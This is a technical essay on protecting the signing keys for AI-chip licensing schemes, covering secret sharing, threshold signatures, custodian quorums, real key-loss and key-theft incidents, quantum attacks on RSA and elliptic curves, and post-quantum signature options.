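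A designer who wants both a stop control and a licence control should give each its own key, because the two keys need different protection. The stop key has to be available within minutes at any hour, while the licence key can take a few hours to retrieve but is more useful to a thief.

### Sharing a secret

Clipper used exclusive-or to split each key into two parts, so that one dishonest agency could not recover it alone. Recovery required both parts, so the agencies made many copies of them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that divides a secret among several holders and lets any group of a chosen size recover it, even if the others lose their shares.

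It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. The custodians receive:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
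- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Custodians 1 and 2 can see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Custodians 2 and 3 find a change of 5 − 2 = 3 and go back two steps from 2, which gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. Custodians 1 and 3 find a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That is 3 per step, so going back one step from 10 also gives them 7.

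Custodian 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for 11 possibilities. Each is equally likely because the dealer chose the slope at random. No amount of computing can narrow them down, even on a future codebreaking machine. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number at least as large as the key. To require three custodians instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine.

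The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret. They add a second random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The shares become 4, 1 and 9, and any two of them still give 7. A thief who copied custodian 1's old share of 10 and later stole custodian 2's new share of 1 would calculate 8 instead of 7. Regular replacement therefore forces a thief to collect enough shares within one period, provided the custodians destroy the old ones. It also allows a custodian to retire without anyone changing the public key in the chips.

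Shamir's scheme does not protect a secret while it is in use. The dealer knows the whole secret at the start. The custodians reassemble it whenever they need it, and whoever controls the computer they use can keep a copy. Clipper's designers relied on the police to erase each unit key when a wiretap ended, and on audit records to show that they had.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature closes that gap. Each custodian uses their own share to calculate part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. In the toy RSA example, the private key 7 turned the message 4 into the signature 16. Suppose one custodian holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to 7:

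1. The holder of 3 calculates 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves 31.
2. The holder of 4 calculates 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 and divides by 33, which leaves 25.
3. Somebody multiplies the results. 31 × 25 = 775, which leaves 16 when divided by 33.

That is the same signature, though neither custodian revealed a share and nobody reconstructed the key, 7. These numbers are too small to be safe, since the holder of 4 can tell that the key is at least 4. Practical schemes use large random shares and combine this idea with Shamir's, so that any m of n custodians can sign. The custodians can also generate the key jointly, so that no single machine ever holds it.

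The elliptic-curve signatures that Petrie would use in the security blocks are harder to divide among custodians. Their formula multiplies two secret numbers, so the custodians have to exchange several rounds of messages to produce one signature. This is practical between servers but awkward for people who keep their shares in safes.

Petrie gives multisignatures as an example of a quorum system. Each custodian has a separate key pair, and the chip counts the valid signatures. If six of nine regulators had to sign, every block would need nine public keys and would check six signatures for each licence. With a threshold signature, the block checks one signature against one key, and the authoriser can change the number of custodians without altering the chip. But unlike a multisignature, a threshold signature usually doesn't show who took part, so if a licence later turned out to be improper,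 investigators would have to rely on the custodians' own records.

### How many custodians

Raising the number of signers protects against theft and increases the danger from loss. Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of losing their share over the life of a scheme, independently of the others. If all three of three custodians must sign, one loss is enough to lock everyone out. The chance of that is

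1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> = 14.3%,

which is worse than trusting one person with the whole key. A scheme that needs three of five custodians fails only if at least three lose their shares:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> = 0.12%.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting each share and needs three shares under either scheme. With three custodians, the chance of getting all three is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 0.0125%. With five, it rises to 0.12%, the same as the chance of loss, because there are more people to steal from.

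| Signers needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

A three-of-five scheme makes losing the key about 120 times less likely than a three-of-three scheme does, but makes theft about nine times more likely. That is a good trade for a licence key, because losing it would disable every chip. Petrie's six-of-nine scheme is safer than three-of-five against both loss and theft, though any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to take part.

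The autumn 2025 election for officers and directors of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, illustrates the second row of the table. The association used Helios, a voting system that keeps each ballot encrypted, and set 14 November as the last day for votes (IACR, 2025). Three trustees held shares of the decryption key, and the count needed all three shares, but one trustee lost his. In a statement reproduced in the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure*, the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that the result had become technically impossible to obtain.

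The association had to annul the election and hold it again. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, names the trustee as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer, so inexperience was not the cause. The rule existed to stop any two trustees from secretly reading votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers evidently considered this a much greater danger than locking themselves out. Future elections will need only two of three keys, according to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot. On the assumptions in the table, that cuts the risk of a lockout by a factor of 20 but makes it 58 times easier to collect enough shares for a secret count.

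A licensing authority should never require every custodian to sign. If one of them could not sign, the owners of a million locked chips would have no remedy comparable to an association asking its members to vote again.

### Custodians who fail together

The table's small percentages are correct only if custodians fail independently, but custodians, like the security blocks on a chip, can share a weakness. They may buy the same model of safe, use the same software or work for governments that share intelligence. A 1% chance that such a weakness gives a thief every share at once would raise the risk of theft from 0.12% to 1.1% in a three-of-five scheme, and from almost nothing to 1% in a six-of-nine scheme. A licensing authority would probably gain more from storing shares in different ways than from adding a tenth custodian.

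Coercion also links the custodians' decisions. If three of the five custodians live in one country, its government can order them to sign, and the scheme offers no more protection against that government than a single key would. The same three could also stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. To prevent both, no country should have more than two of the five. If a licence required six of nine signatures, three custodians in one country could neither issue a licence nor block one.

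Custodians can fail together by colluding, without any coercion. An AI company whose chips are about to stop working, for example, might offer them money. Publishing the custodians' names makes secret collusion harder but also makes it easier for a blackmailer to find them. Private deals are harder to make if the custodians are institutions that each require two people to act, but this does little to stop a government that can give those institutions orders.

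Secret sharing also cannot correct bad information. If all nine regulators rely on the same report from a data centre, a forged report may persuade them all to sign. To benefit from having nine custodians, the authoriser would need to give some of them their own means of checking, such as separate inspectors.

### Ceremonies and signing machines

The internet's root zone is a working example of shared custody. It is the top-level directory of the system that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, has signed the directory since 2010 so that computers can detect forged entries. It keeps the master private key at two sites, in California and Virginia, inside hardware security modules. These are tamper-resistant computers that make signatures internally and do not release the key in readable form.

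About four times a year, ICANN holds a key ceremony at one of the sites. Staff and volunteers follow a published script on camera and use the master key to approve the working keys that will sign the directory over the next quarter. Each site has seven volunteers with credentials for its modules, and at least three must take part. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key to an encrypted backup, and any five of them could unlock it if the modules were lost.

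The ceremonies have survived ordinary disruptions. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and a locksmith had to drill it, which delayed the ceremony by a few days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some of them had sent ICANN their physical keys in advance, and staff approved nine months of signatures in one session instead of the usual three months' worth. A licensing authority that issued nine months of licences in advance would be unable to stop the chips during that time.

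A chip-licensing authority would also sign far more often. A million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need a billion licences a day, or about 11,600 a second. ICANN keeps a master key in a safe and uses a working key for daily signing, but this arrangement suits chips badly because a chip with no trustworthy clock cannot detect that a working key has expired. A smuggler who obtained last year's working key could keep using it and never give the chip a newer one.

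One way round this is to sign requests in bulk. The authoriser would calculate a short fingerprint of each request, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results the same way until one fingerprint was left for the whole day. The custodians would sign only that one. Each block would receive the signature and the 30 or so fingerprints that connect its request to the signed one. A billion requests would then need only one signature, which people could approve at a daily ceremony. But the blocks would need more circuitry, and every owner would have to wait for the ceremony.

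If the authoriser signs automatically instead, an intruder who takes over the server in front of the hardware security module can't copy the key but can request signatures until somebody notices. Suppose the module makes 1,000 signatures a second and the chips use Petrie's firmware licences, which an owner can save up. In one hour the intruder could obtain 3.6 million licences, enough to run 10,000 chips on seven-day licences for almost seven years. With the nonce protocol, the intruder could license only chips that were sending requests during that hour. The module should also refuse unusually large allowances and limit how many licences it signs in an hour.

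### The Microsoft signing key

A theft from Microsoft in 2023 shows how long a stolen signing key can remain useful. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained a private key that the company used to sign login tokens, small files that identify a user to an email server. They forged tokens to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government accounts too.

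The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and had not yet built an automatic one. A licensing authority would also be tempted to put off replacing its key, because a mistake could halt every customer's chips, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

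The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because it kept detailed records of access to its mailboxes and had set up an alert for unusual activity. Microsoft's servers accepted the forged tokens as valid, as a chip would accept forged licences. The board also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The case also shows that a stolen signing key can expose private data, even though it isn't used for decryption. The theft exposed tens of thousands of private emails because the servers released data to anyone with a valid signature. Keys for chip licences would be safer only if a licence does nothing except let the chip run. If engineers later let the same key approve firmware updates or remote access, a thief could use it to reach the owner's data.

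### Limiting and repairing the damage

Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different authorisation key, so that a thief who gets one key can unlock only one batch. With 100 batches of 10,000 chips, that would be 1% of the total. This helps only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, because a thief who finds all 100 in one module can still unlock every chip. More keys also mean more chances to lose one. If each key has a 0.1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one of 100 is 9.5%. The expected number of disabled chips is the same as with a single key, but losing a key would disable only one batch, whose owners the authoriser could afford to compensate, instead of every chip.

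Because the public key is part of the circuit, each new key requires a change to the masks, the templates that print the circuit onto the silicon. The added expense would encourage manufacturers to make the batches large.

Abelson and colleagues mention that Stuxnet and another piece of malware relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies, and that a compromised key has to be replaced. Replacing a key can take years, even for ordinary software. ICANN planned to change the root zone's master key for the first time in October 2017 but postponed the change by a year because some network operators' computers did not appear ready to accept the new key.

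In Petrie's firmware version of licensing, the manufacturer could put a new public key in an update. This would work well if the old key were lost, since honest owners would install the update to get their chips working again. But if the key were stolen, a smuggler with forged licences would keep the old firmware, so the new key would protect only future chips and those of cooperative owners.

With wired-in keys, the manufacturer has to prepare for lost or stolen keys before making the chip. It could include three public keys and require valid signatures from any two. If the authoriser lost one private key, it could carry on with the others, and a thief with one key could not issue a licence. The authoriser could also divide each private key among custodians, preferably a different group for each key. The scheme would survive one loss and one theft, but nobody could restore its safety margin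 afterwards, because the public keys in existing chips could not be changed.

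## Quantum attacks on the keys and signatures that resist them

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Custodians, safes and quorums protect the private key from theft, but they would not prevent this attack.

### Finding a hidden period

Shor's algorithm breaks an RSA key by finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, the toy public key (33, 3) has the private key 7. The attacker picks a number, say 5, raises it to successive powers, and keeps the remainder after dividing each by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1 before they repeat, so the period is 10.

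An ordinary computer can do the rest. Halfway through the cycle, the remainder is 23. The numbers on either side of it, 22 and 24, multiply to 528, which is a multiple of 33, so each probably shares a factor with 33. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, and the largest that divides both 24 and 33 is 3. The attacker uses these factors to calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. If a starting number fails, as 2 does, the attacker tries another.

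If a 600-digit number replaces 33, the cycle is too long to write out, but a quantum computer can still find its length. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so 11 qubits can hold a combination of all the numbers from 0 to 2,047. The machine uses these as exponents, calculates all the remainders in one pass and measures the remainder. If it gets 26, the exponents still in the combination are 3, 13, 23 and so on, ten apart.

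Before measuring the exponents, the machine applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, because measuring them now would give one at random and wouldn't reveal the period. After the transform, a measurement will probably give a number close to a multiple of 2,048 ÷ 10 = 204.8, such as 614, which is almost exactly 3 × 204.8. The attacker sees that 614/2,048 is very close to 3/10 and reads the period, 10, from the denominator.

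Elliptic-curve keys, which Petrie would use in the security blocks, have a different hidden pattern. Points on the curve can be added together, and the public key Q is the sum of *d* copies of a fixed point G, where *d* is the private key. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) presents a set of practice problems for quantum computers, the smallest of which uses 31 points. Suppose *d* is 7. Then *x* copies of G plus *y* copies of Q make *x* + 7*y* copies of G, and the count returns to 0 at 31. The (*x*, *y*) pairs (10, 0), (3, 1) and (27, 2) therefore all lead to the same point. The quantum computer works on every pair at once, and the Fourier transform gives two numbers, the second of which is 7 times the first, again counting from 0 at 31. For example, it might give 5 and 4, since 35 leaves 4 when divided by 31. The attacker can then work out that *d* is 7, because no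 other number below 31 turns 5 into 4.

The best non-quantum attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is out of reach. Longer keys would make that attack harder but do little against Shor's algorithm. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits less than doubles the number of error-corrected qubits the attacker needs and multiplies the number of gates (basic operations) by about six (Gidney, 2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*).

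### Searching for a symmetric key

Symmetric ciphers such as AES have no comparable pattern, so an attacker has to search for the key. Grover's algorithm speeds up the search. It starts with an equal combination of all possible keys, and each step raises the chance of measuring the right one. With 1,024 possible keys, an ordinary search takes about 512 tries on average, while Grover's takes about 25 steps. The number of steps grows with the square root of the number of keys.

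A 128-bit key would therefore take about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, and a 256-bit key about 2<sup>128</sup>, so doubling the key length cancels the speed-up. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that the steps also have to run one after another. Extra machines therefore help less than in an ordinary search, and a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten times sooner than one. Petrie's symmetric blocks use 256-bit keys, which puts them well out of range of this attack.

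### How large a machine Shor's algorithm needs

Today's qubits make errors too often for a long calculation. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit to detect and correct errors. Researchers estimating the resources needed for an attack also count Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1, because these account for most of the running time.

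Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common key size, would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's 2025 estimate is 897,864, rounded up to a million. Much of the saving comes from calculating with approximate remainders, which need fewer logical qubits, and from storing each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. The smaller machine is slower. An attacker should expect to need nine runs of about 12 hours each, or about five days in total.

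Elliptic-curve keys are shorter and take a smaller quantum computer to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, describes two versions of an attack on a 256-bit curve. One needs no more than 1,200 logical qubits but up to 90 million Toffoli gates. The other brings the gates down to 70 million by using up to 1,450 logical qubits. On a superconducting machine, whose qubits are small electrical circuits, either version needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The first takes 23 minutes and the second takes 18. The team kept its circuits secret but published a mathematical proof that it had them. About three months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described circuits with similar requirements.

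Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the assumptions about the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changes those assumptions and describes a design that packs logical qubits more densely and needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits to break RSA-2048. Babbush and colleagues reply that the design connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that cannot be drawn flat, that its codes still lack extensive simulations, and that the attack would take nearly a month. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) reduces the ten connections to eight in a design that needs 120,820 qubits.

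Machines that use single atoms held by lasers can move their qubits, which makes distant connections easier, but they are much slower. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assume that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in the superconducting designs. A machine with about 12,000 atoms would need 264 days to break a 256-bit curve. Breaking it in ten days would take about 26,000 atoms, not the 10,000 in the title, and assumes that many operations can run in parallel. They call the ten-day estimate preliminary.

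| Design | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Superconducting, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Superconducting, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | The same |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Ten connections per qubit |
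| Neutral atoms, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 12,000 | 264 days | 1-millisecond rounds |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | The same, with parallel operations |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | The same, with parallel operations |

Estimates for other designs vary widely. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 takes about five times as many atoms as Cain and colleagues do. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for the same key. Cat qubits are built to suppress one kind of error, so its qubit count is not comparable with the others. Companies that build or design quantum computers produced several of the lowest estimates, including those for Pinnacle and the 12,000-atom machine. The 500,000-qubit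 estimate looks like the most useful for planning, because it assumes a larger version of hardware that already works.

### Gate counts for part of an attack

Some of the latest gate counts look much lower than these but cover only part of an attack. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes 28 large steps, each adding one point on the curve to another. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to perform one such addition with fewer qubits and gates. The best entry needed 1,151 logical qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, down from 2,715 and almost 4 million. A whole attack would take roughly 42 million gates, including all 28 additions and the point lookups. That is still well below the March 2026 figure of 70 million.

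In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (25 November 2026), Guang, Xiong and colleagues report a calculation that uses 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates per run. Recovering a key takes 102 runs, or about 1.2 billion gates in total. The usual approach takes one run of 39.3 million gates, with perhaps two repeats if it fails. The researchers accept the extra work because a logical qubit has to stay free of errors only until its run ends. Shorter runs might let an early, less reliable machine break a key at an earlier date, though the calculation would take longer.

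Estimates of the quantum resources needed to break RSA are still falling too. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) proposes a way to factor RSA-2048 with fewer Toffoli gates.

### The machines that exist

In June 2026 the largest quantum computers had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and no experiment had produced more than about 100 logical ones, according to Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*. The Google-led estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is more than 400 times as large. The gap is wider for machines with good error correction. Google's Willow chip, which has shown that errors fall as more physical qubits encode each logical qubit, has 105 physical qubits.

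Neutral-atom machines look closer to the size an attack requires. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, half of what the 264-day attack needs, but they have not yet computed with an array of that size. Cain and colleagues put the largest error-corrected processor of this kind at about 500 atoms, and each of its rounds took several milliseconds instead of the one millisecond that the estimates assume. Nobody has shown that a machine can combine the size, accuracy and speed in those estimates.

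Forecasts of when such a machine will exist vary by more than a decade. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give scenarios in which a machine breaks a 256-bit elliptic curve between 2027 and 2033. Gershteyn and Alber, who are not quantum engineers, combine expert surveys with a model of hardware growth and put the chance at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Their 2035 figure ranges from 8% to 24% depending on how much weight they give the surveys.

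### What an attacker could forge

If an attacker recovered a licence key, the expiring-licence system would fail open, just as it would after a theft. Extra security blocks would not help if they all used the same public key, because one calculation would unlock them all. Requiring a quorum of signatures would add little protection. If a licence needed six of nine signatures, the attacker would have to recover six keys, which at 23 minutes each would take less than two and a half hours.

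A slow quantum computer would be enough to break a chip's key, because the chip exposes its public key for years and an attacker could wait the 264 days the machine would need. Babbush and colleagues distinguish such a machine from the fast one a thief would need to intercept a Bitcoin payment, which exposes the public key for only a few minutes before it is final. Giving each batch of chips its own key would help against a slow machine. Breaking the keys of 100 batches in turn would take 72 years at 264 days each, but only 38 hours on a superconducting machine that took 23 minutes per key.

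Keeping the public key secret is not a practical defence either. A laboratory could read it from the circuits of a single chip.

The other controls have the same weakness if they rely on RSA or elliptic curves, so an attacker could also forge stop commands. Babbush and colleagues note that elliptic-curve signatures also protect firmware updates and secure boot, which checks a machine's software at start-up. An attacker could sign firmware that removed the licensing or added a back door. They could also calculate a chip's private attestation key from its public key, sign a false report and get a key server to release an encrypted model.

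Replacing the key would be as hard as after a theft. If the manufacturer has wired the public key into the circuit, as in Petrie's main design, those blocks would offer no protection for the rest of the chip's life. An update could replace the key in the firmware version, but if the chip checks its firmware with a signature that a quantum computer can forge, the attacker could also send out firmware updates.

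### Recorded secrets

An attacker cannot forge licence signatures until a quantum computer can break the signing keys. If the authoriser replaces the vulnerable chips before then, the attacker gains nothing from having collected their public keys.

Encrypted data is at risk before then, because attackers can record it and decrypt it later. In a typical escrow scheme, a device encrypts its storage with a symmetric key, encrypts that key with the escrow agent's public key, and keeps the result, called the escrow package, with the data. An attacker who used Shor's algorithm once to work out the agent's private key could open every recorded package made with that public key, including those from devices discarded long before.

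In a 2019 paper, Princeton University CITP expected the first quantum computers able to break encryption to be scarce and costly, so their owners would save them for the most valuable targets. As the cost fell, older and less important packages would become worth opening. CITP thought the main effect on escrow would be a forced move to newer encryption methods that cryptographers had tested less thoroughly. The tested options have improved since then.

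Encrypted AI models are exposed in the same way. If a key server sends the model's key over a connection protected by an elliptic-curve key exchange, an attacker could record the connection, copy the encrypted weights and wait for a quantum computer. By then the model might be ten years old and worth little commercially, but the attacker would have a copy that no authoriser could stop. Developers can avoid this by changing the key exchange. Żarski and colleagues say this is possible now at little cost, but they consider signatures harder to change.

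### Chips that outlast their keys

Mosca's inequality, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, is a simple test of whether a change of cryptography is urgent. For data, it adds the time needed to change the system to the time the data must stay secret. If the total is longer than the wait for a code-breaking machine, some of the data will be exposed. For a chip with a wired-in key, the equivalent condition is

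design time + years on sale + service life > years until a code-breaking machine.

Suppose a manufacturer spends three years designing a locked chip, starting in January 2027, then sells it for two years, and customers use each chip for five. The left-hand side is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 years, so the last chips go out of use in January 2037. Interpolating between Gershteyn and Alber's figures puts the chance of a code-breaking machine by then at a little over one in five. If customers kept each chip for ten years, the chance would be more than one in three.

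The inequality shows that some chips would be exposed but doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain. If the machine arrived in January 2036 and sales had been steady, half the chips would already be out of service and the rest would have six months left on average. The attacker would gain about 5% of the chips' lifetime computing. But a smuggler might run the chips for longer, and an attacker who broke a stop command or firmware key could do serious damage in a day.

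A manufacturer could still fix the design cheaply in 2027 but not after production. Similarly, Gidney supports changing cryptography by the 2030s because security should not depend on slow progress in quantum computing, not because a large quantum computer is likely by 2030.

### Signatures made from hashes

The most cautious replacement uses only a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Calculating a fingerprint is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from one. To prepare to sign one bit, the key's owner chooses two random secrets and publishes the fingerprint of each. The owner signs a 0 by revealing the first secret or a 1 by revealing the second, and anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published fingerprint. Signing a 256-bit message this way means revealing 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total.

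LMS and XMSS, two standard schemes, shorten this with chains. The owner hashes a secret 255 times and publishes the last result. To sign the number 100, the owner reveals the result after 100 hashes, and the checker hashes it another 155 times, which should give the published value. A forger could hash the revealed result once more to sign 101, so the owner also signs a checksum that goes down when any number in the message goes up. The forger would then have to reverse a hash in a checksum chain, which is infeasible. With LMS, a 32-byte message takes 34 chains, including two for the checksum.

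Each set of chains is safe to use only once, because signing a second message would reveal more of the secrets. The owner therefore creates many sets and combines their fingerprints in pairs, as in bulk signing, until one is left to serve as the public key. If the resulting tree has 20 levels, it covers about a million signatures. Each LMS signature then contains 34 chain values and 20 fingerprints that link it to the public key. These take 32 bytes each, and another 44 bytes of other data bring the signature to 1,772 bytes.

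The authoriser has to keep a reliable record of which sets it has used, which complicates the backups that protect against losing a key. If an authoriser restores last month's backup and resumes signing from there, it reuses sets from the past month, and an attacker may be able to combine two signatures made with the same set into a forgery. Two signing sites would need separate parts of the tree.

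SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that NIST standardised in 2024, needs no such record. It has so many sets of secrets that signers can pick one effectively at random with almost no risk of a harmful repeat. Its signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes or more, and take much longer to produce.

### Signatures made from lattices

ML-DSA, another NIST standard from 2024, gives smaller signatures than SLH-DSA and also doesn't require the signer to keep count of signatures. Its security depends on how hard it is to solve equations that contain small errors. In a toy version that uses remainders after division by 97, the owner keeps the number 2 and the error 1 secret and publishes 35 and 71, where 71 = 35 × 2 + 1.

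1. To sign, the owner picks a random small number, say 10, and calculates 35 × 10 = 350, which leaves 59.
2. The owner hashes the message together with a rounded version of 59. Suppose this gives 3.
3. The signature is the 3 and 10 + 3 × 2 = 16.
4. The checker calculates 35 × 16 − 3 × 71 = 347, which leaves 56.
5. That is close to 59, so it rounds to the same value. The checker hashes it with the message, gets 3 again and accepts the signature.

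A forger must find a small number that passes this test in place of 16. With numbers this small, trial and error would find the secret 2 at once. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 1,024 secret numbers and 1,024 errors, and the best known attacks take exponentially longer as the problem grows, even on a quantum computer. The owner also discards any signature that might reveal something about the secrets and tries again with a new random number.

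No one has proved that these problems are hard. Żarski and colleagues point out that "quantum-resistant" means only that nobody has published an efficient attack. An ordinary computer can break SIKE, an encryption scheme that looked promising until 2022. In July 2026, the designers of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST selection, withdrew it after somebody found a better attack. ML-DSA has had much more scrutiny than HAWK, but if someone broke it, a wired-in lock could not switch to another scheme through a software update, as a website could. Hash-based signatures therefore look like the better choice for a key that nobody can change.

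### The size of the licences

Larger signatures matter because every security block needs its own licence. The table shows how much data a chip with 10,000 blocks would receive each time it renewed its licences.

| Method | Bytes per licence | Total for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric key (AES-256) | 16 | 0.16 MB |
| Elliptic curve | 64 | 0.64 MB |
| LMS, 20 levels | 1,772 | 17.7 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest) | 2,420 | 24.2 MB |
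| XMSS, 20 levels | 2,820 | 28.2 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 (largest) | 4,627 | 46.3 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 78.6 MB |

For a data centre with 10,000 chips and daily licences, signing with the smallest version of ML-DSA would produce 242 GB of data a day. A one-gigabit connection would carry that in about half an hour, and the SLH-DSA equivalent in an hour and three-quarters. An ordinary data centre could manage these volumes, but they would rule out sending licences by email and would strain the satellite links Petrie suggests as a fallback.

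LMS would also run out of signatures quickly with individual licences. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion signatures a day, and the largest standard LMS tree, which allows about 33.5 million, would last less than five minutes.

Signing each day's requests together would solve both problems and take only 1,826 signatures in five years. Each chip could combine its own blocks' nonces and send the authoriser a single fingerprint. It would receive one LMS signature and about 20 linking fingerprints in return, a little over 2 kB, and distribute them to its blocks. Smugglers could exploit this by including nonces from other chips in a legitimate chip's fingerprint. To prevent this, the blocks would have to reject any chain of fingerprints longer than the standard length, and the designer would have to leave no spare places for extra nonces, for example by putting exactly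 8,192 or 16,384 blocks on each chip.

The blocks would also need more than the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each. ML-DSA works with groups of 256 numbers, each 23 bits long. At the usual six transistors per bit of memory, storing one group takes about 35,000 transistors, which leaves almost none for the calculation. Hash-based signatures need less memory because the block can check one chain at a time. The extra size is not a serious obstacle in either case, since 10,000 blocks of 200,000 transistors each would take up 2.5% of an H100.

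### Deadlines and secure boot

US agencies have treated firmware signing as one of the first uses of cryptography to change, because equipment often keeps the same verification key for life. In 2022 the NSA asked suppliers of national security systems to support and prefer post-quantum signatures for software and firmware by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. It accepted LMS and XMSS for this purpose and later added ML-DSA-87. These rules cover military and intelligence systems, not commercial AI chips, but a manufacturer that sells to both markets has a reason to build one design.

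NIST's draft plan for civilian systems, which Gidney endorses, discourages the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbids them after 2035. The example chip with a ten-year horizon would still be in use in 2036, so an elliptic-curve lock would miss both deadlines.

Chip makers have the components to meet these dates. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia support Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware at start-up. Its first version could check LMS signatures alongside elliptic-curve ones, and version 2.0 added circuits for ML-DSA. An AI chip that includes Caliptra 2.0 has the hardware for post-quantum secure boot, but the manufacturer still has to turn on the post-quantum check and require it. A chip that accepts either kind of signature is no safer than before, because an attacker would forge the elliptic-curve one. A regulator should therefore ask how each chip model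 is configured, not just whether it includes Caliptra.

Secure boot protects only the firmware. A chip that checked its firmware with ML-DSA but its licences with elliptic-curve signatures would still run on licences forged with a quantum computer.

### Shared secrets instead of signatures

Shor's algorithm does not work against symmetric keys, which also have the smallest licences in the table. In Petrie's version, each block stores a 256-bit key and the authoriser keeps a copy. The block sends a nonce, the authoriser encrypts it with that key, and the block checks the result. An attacker who recorded the exchange could test guesses on a quantum computer, but Grover's algorithm would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A quantum computer would not help against Petrie's block with no cryptography, because the attacker has to submit each guess to the block itself.

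Both types, however, require the authoriser to guard a copy of every secret. For a million chips with 10,000 symmetric blocks each, the keys take up 320 GB. The authoriser has to keep the whole database accessible to answer daily requests, and backups create more copies to guard. It could instead calculate each block's key from the block's number and one master key, which would fit inside a hardware security module, but then anyone who stole the master key could calculate every block's key. Using a different master key for each batch would limit how many keys one theft exposes.

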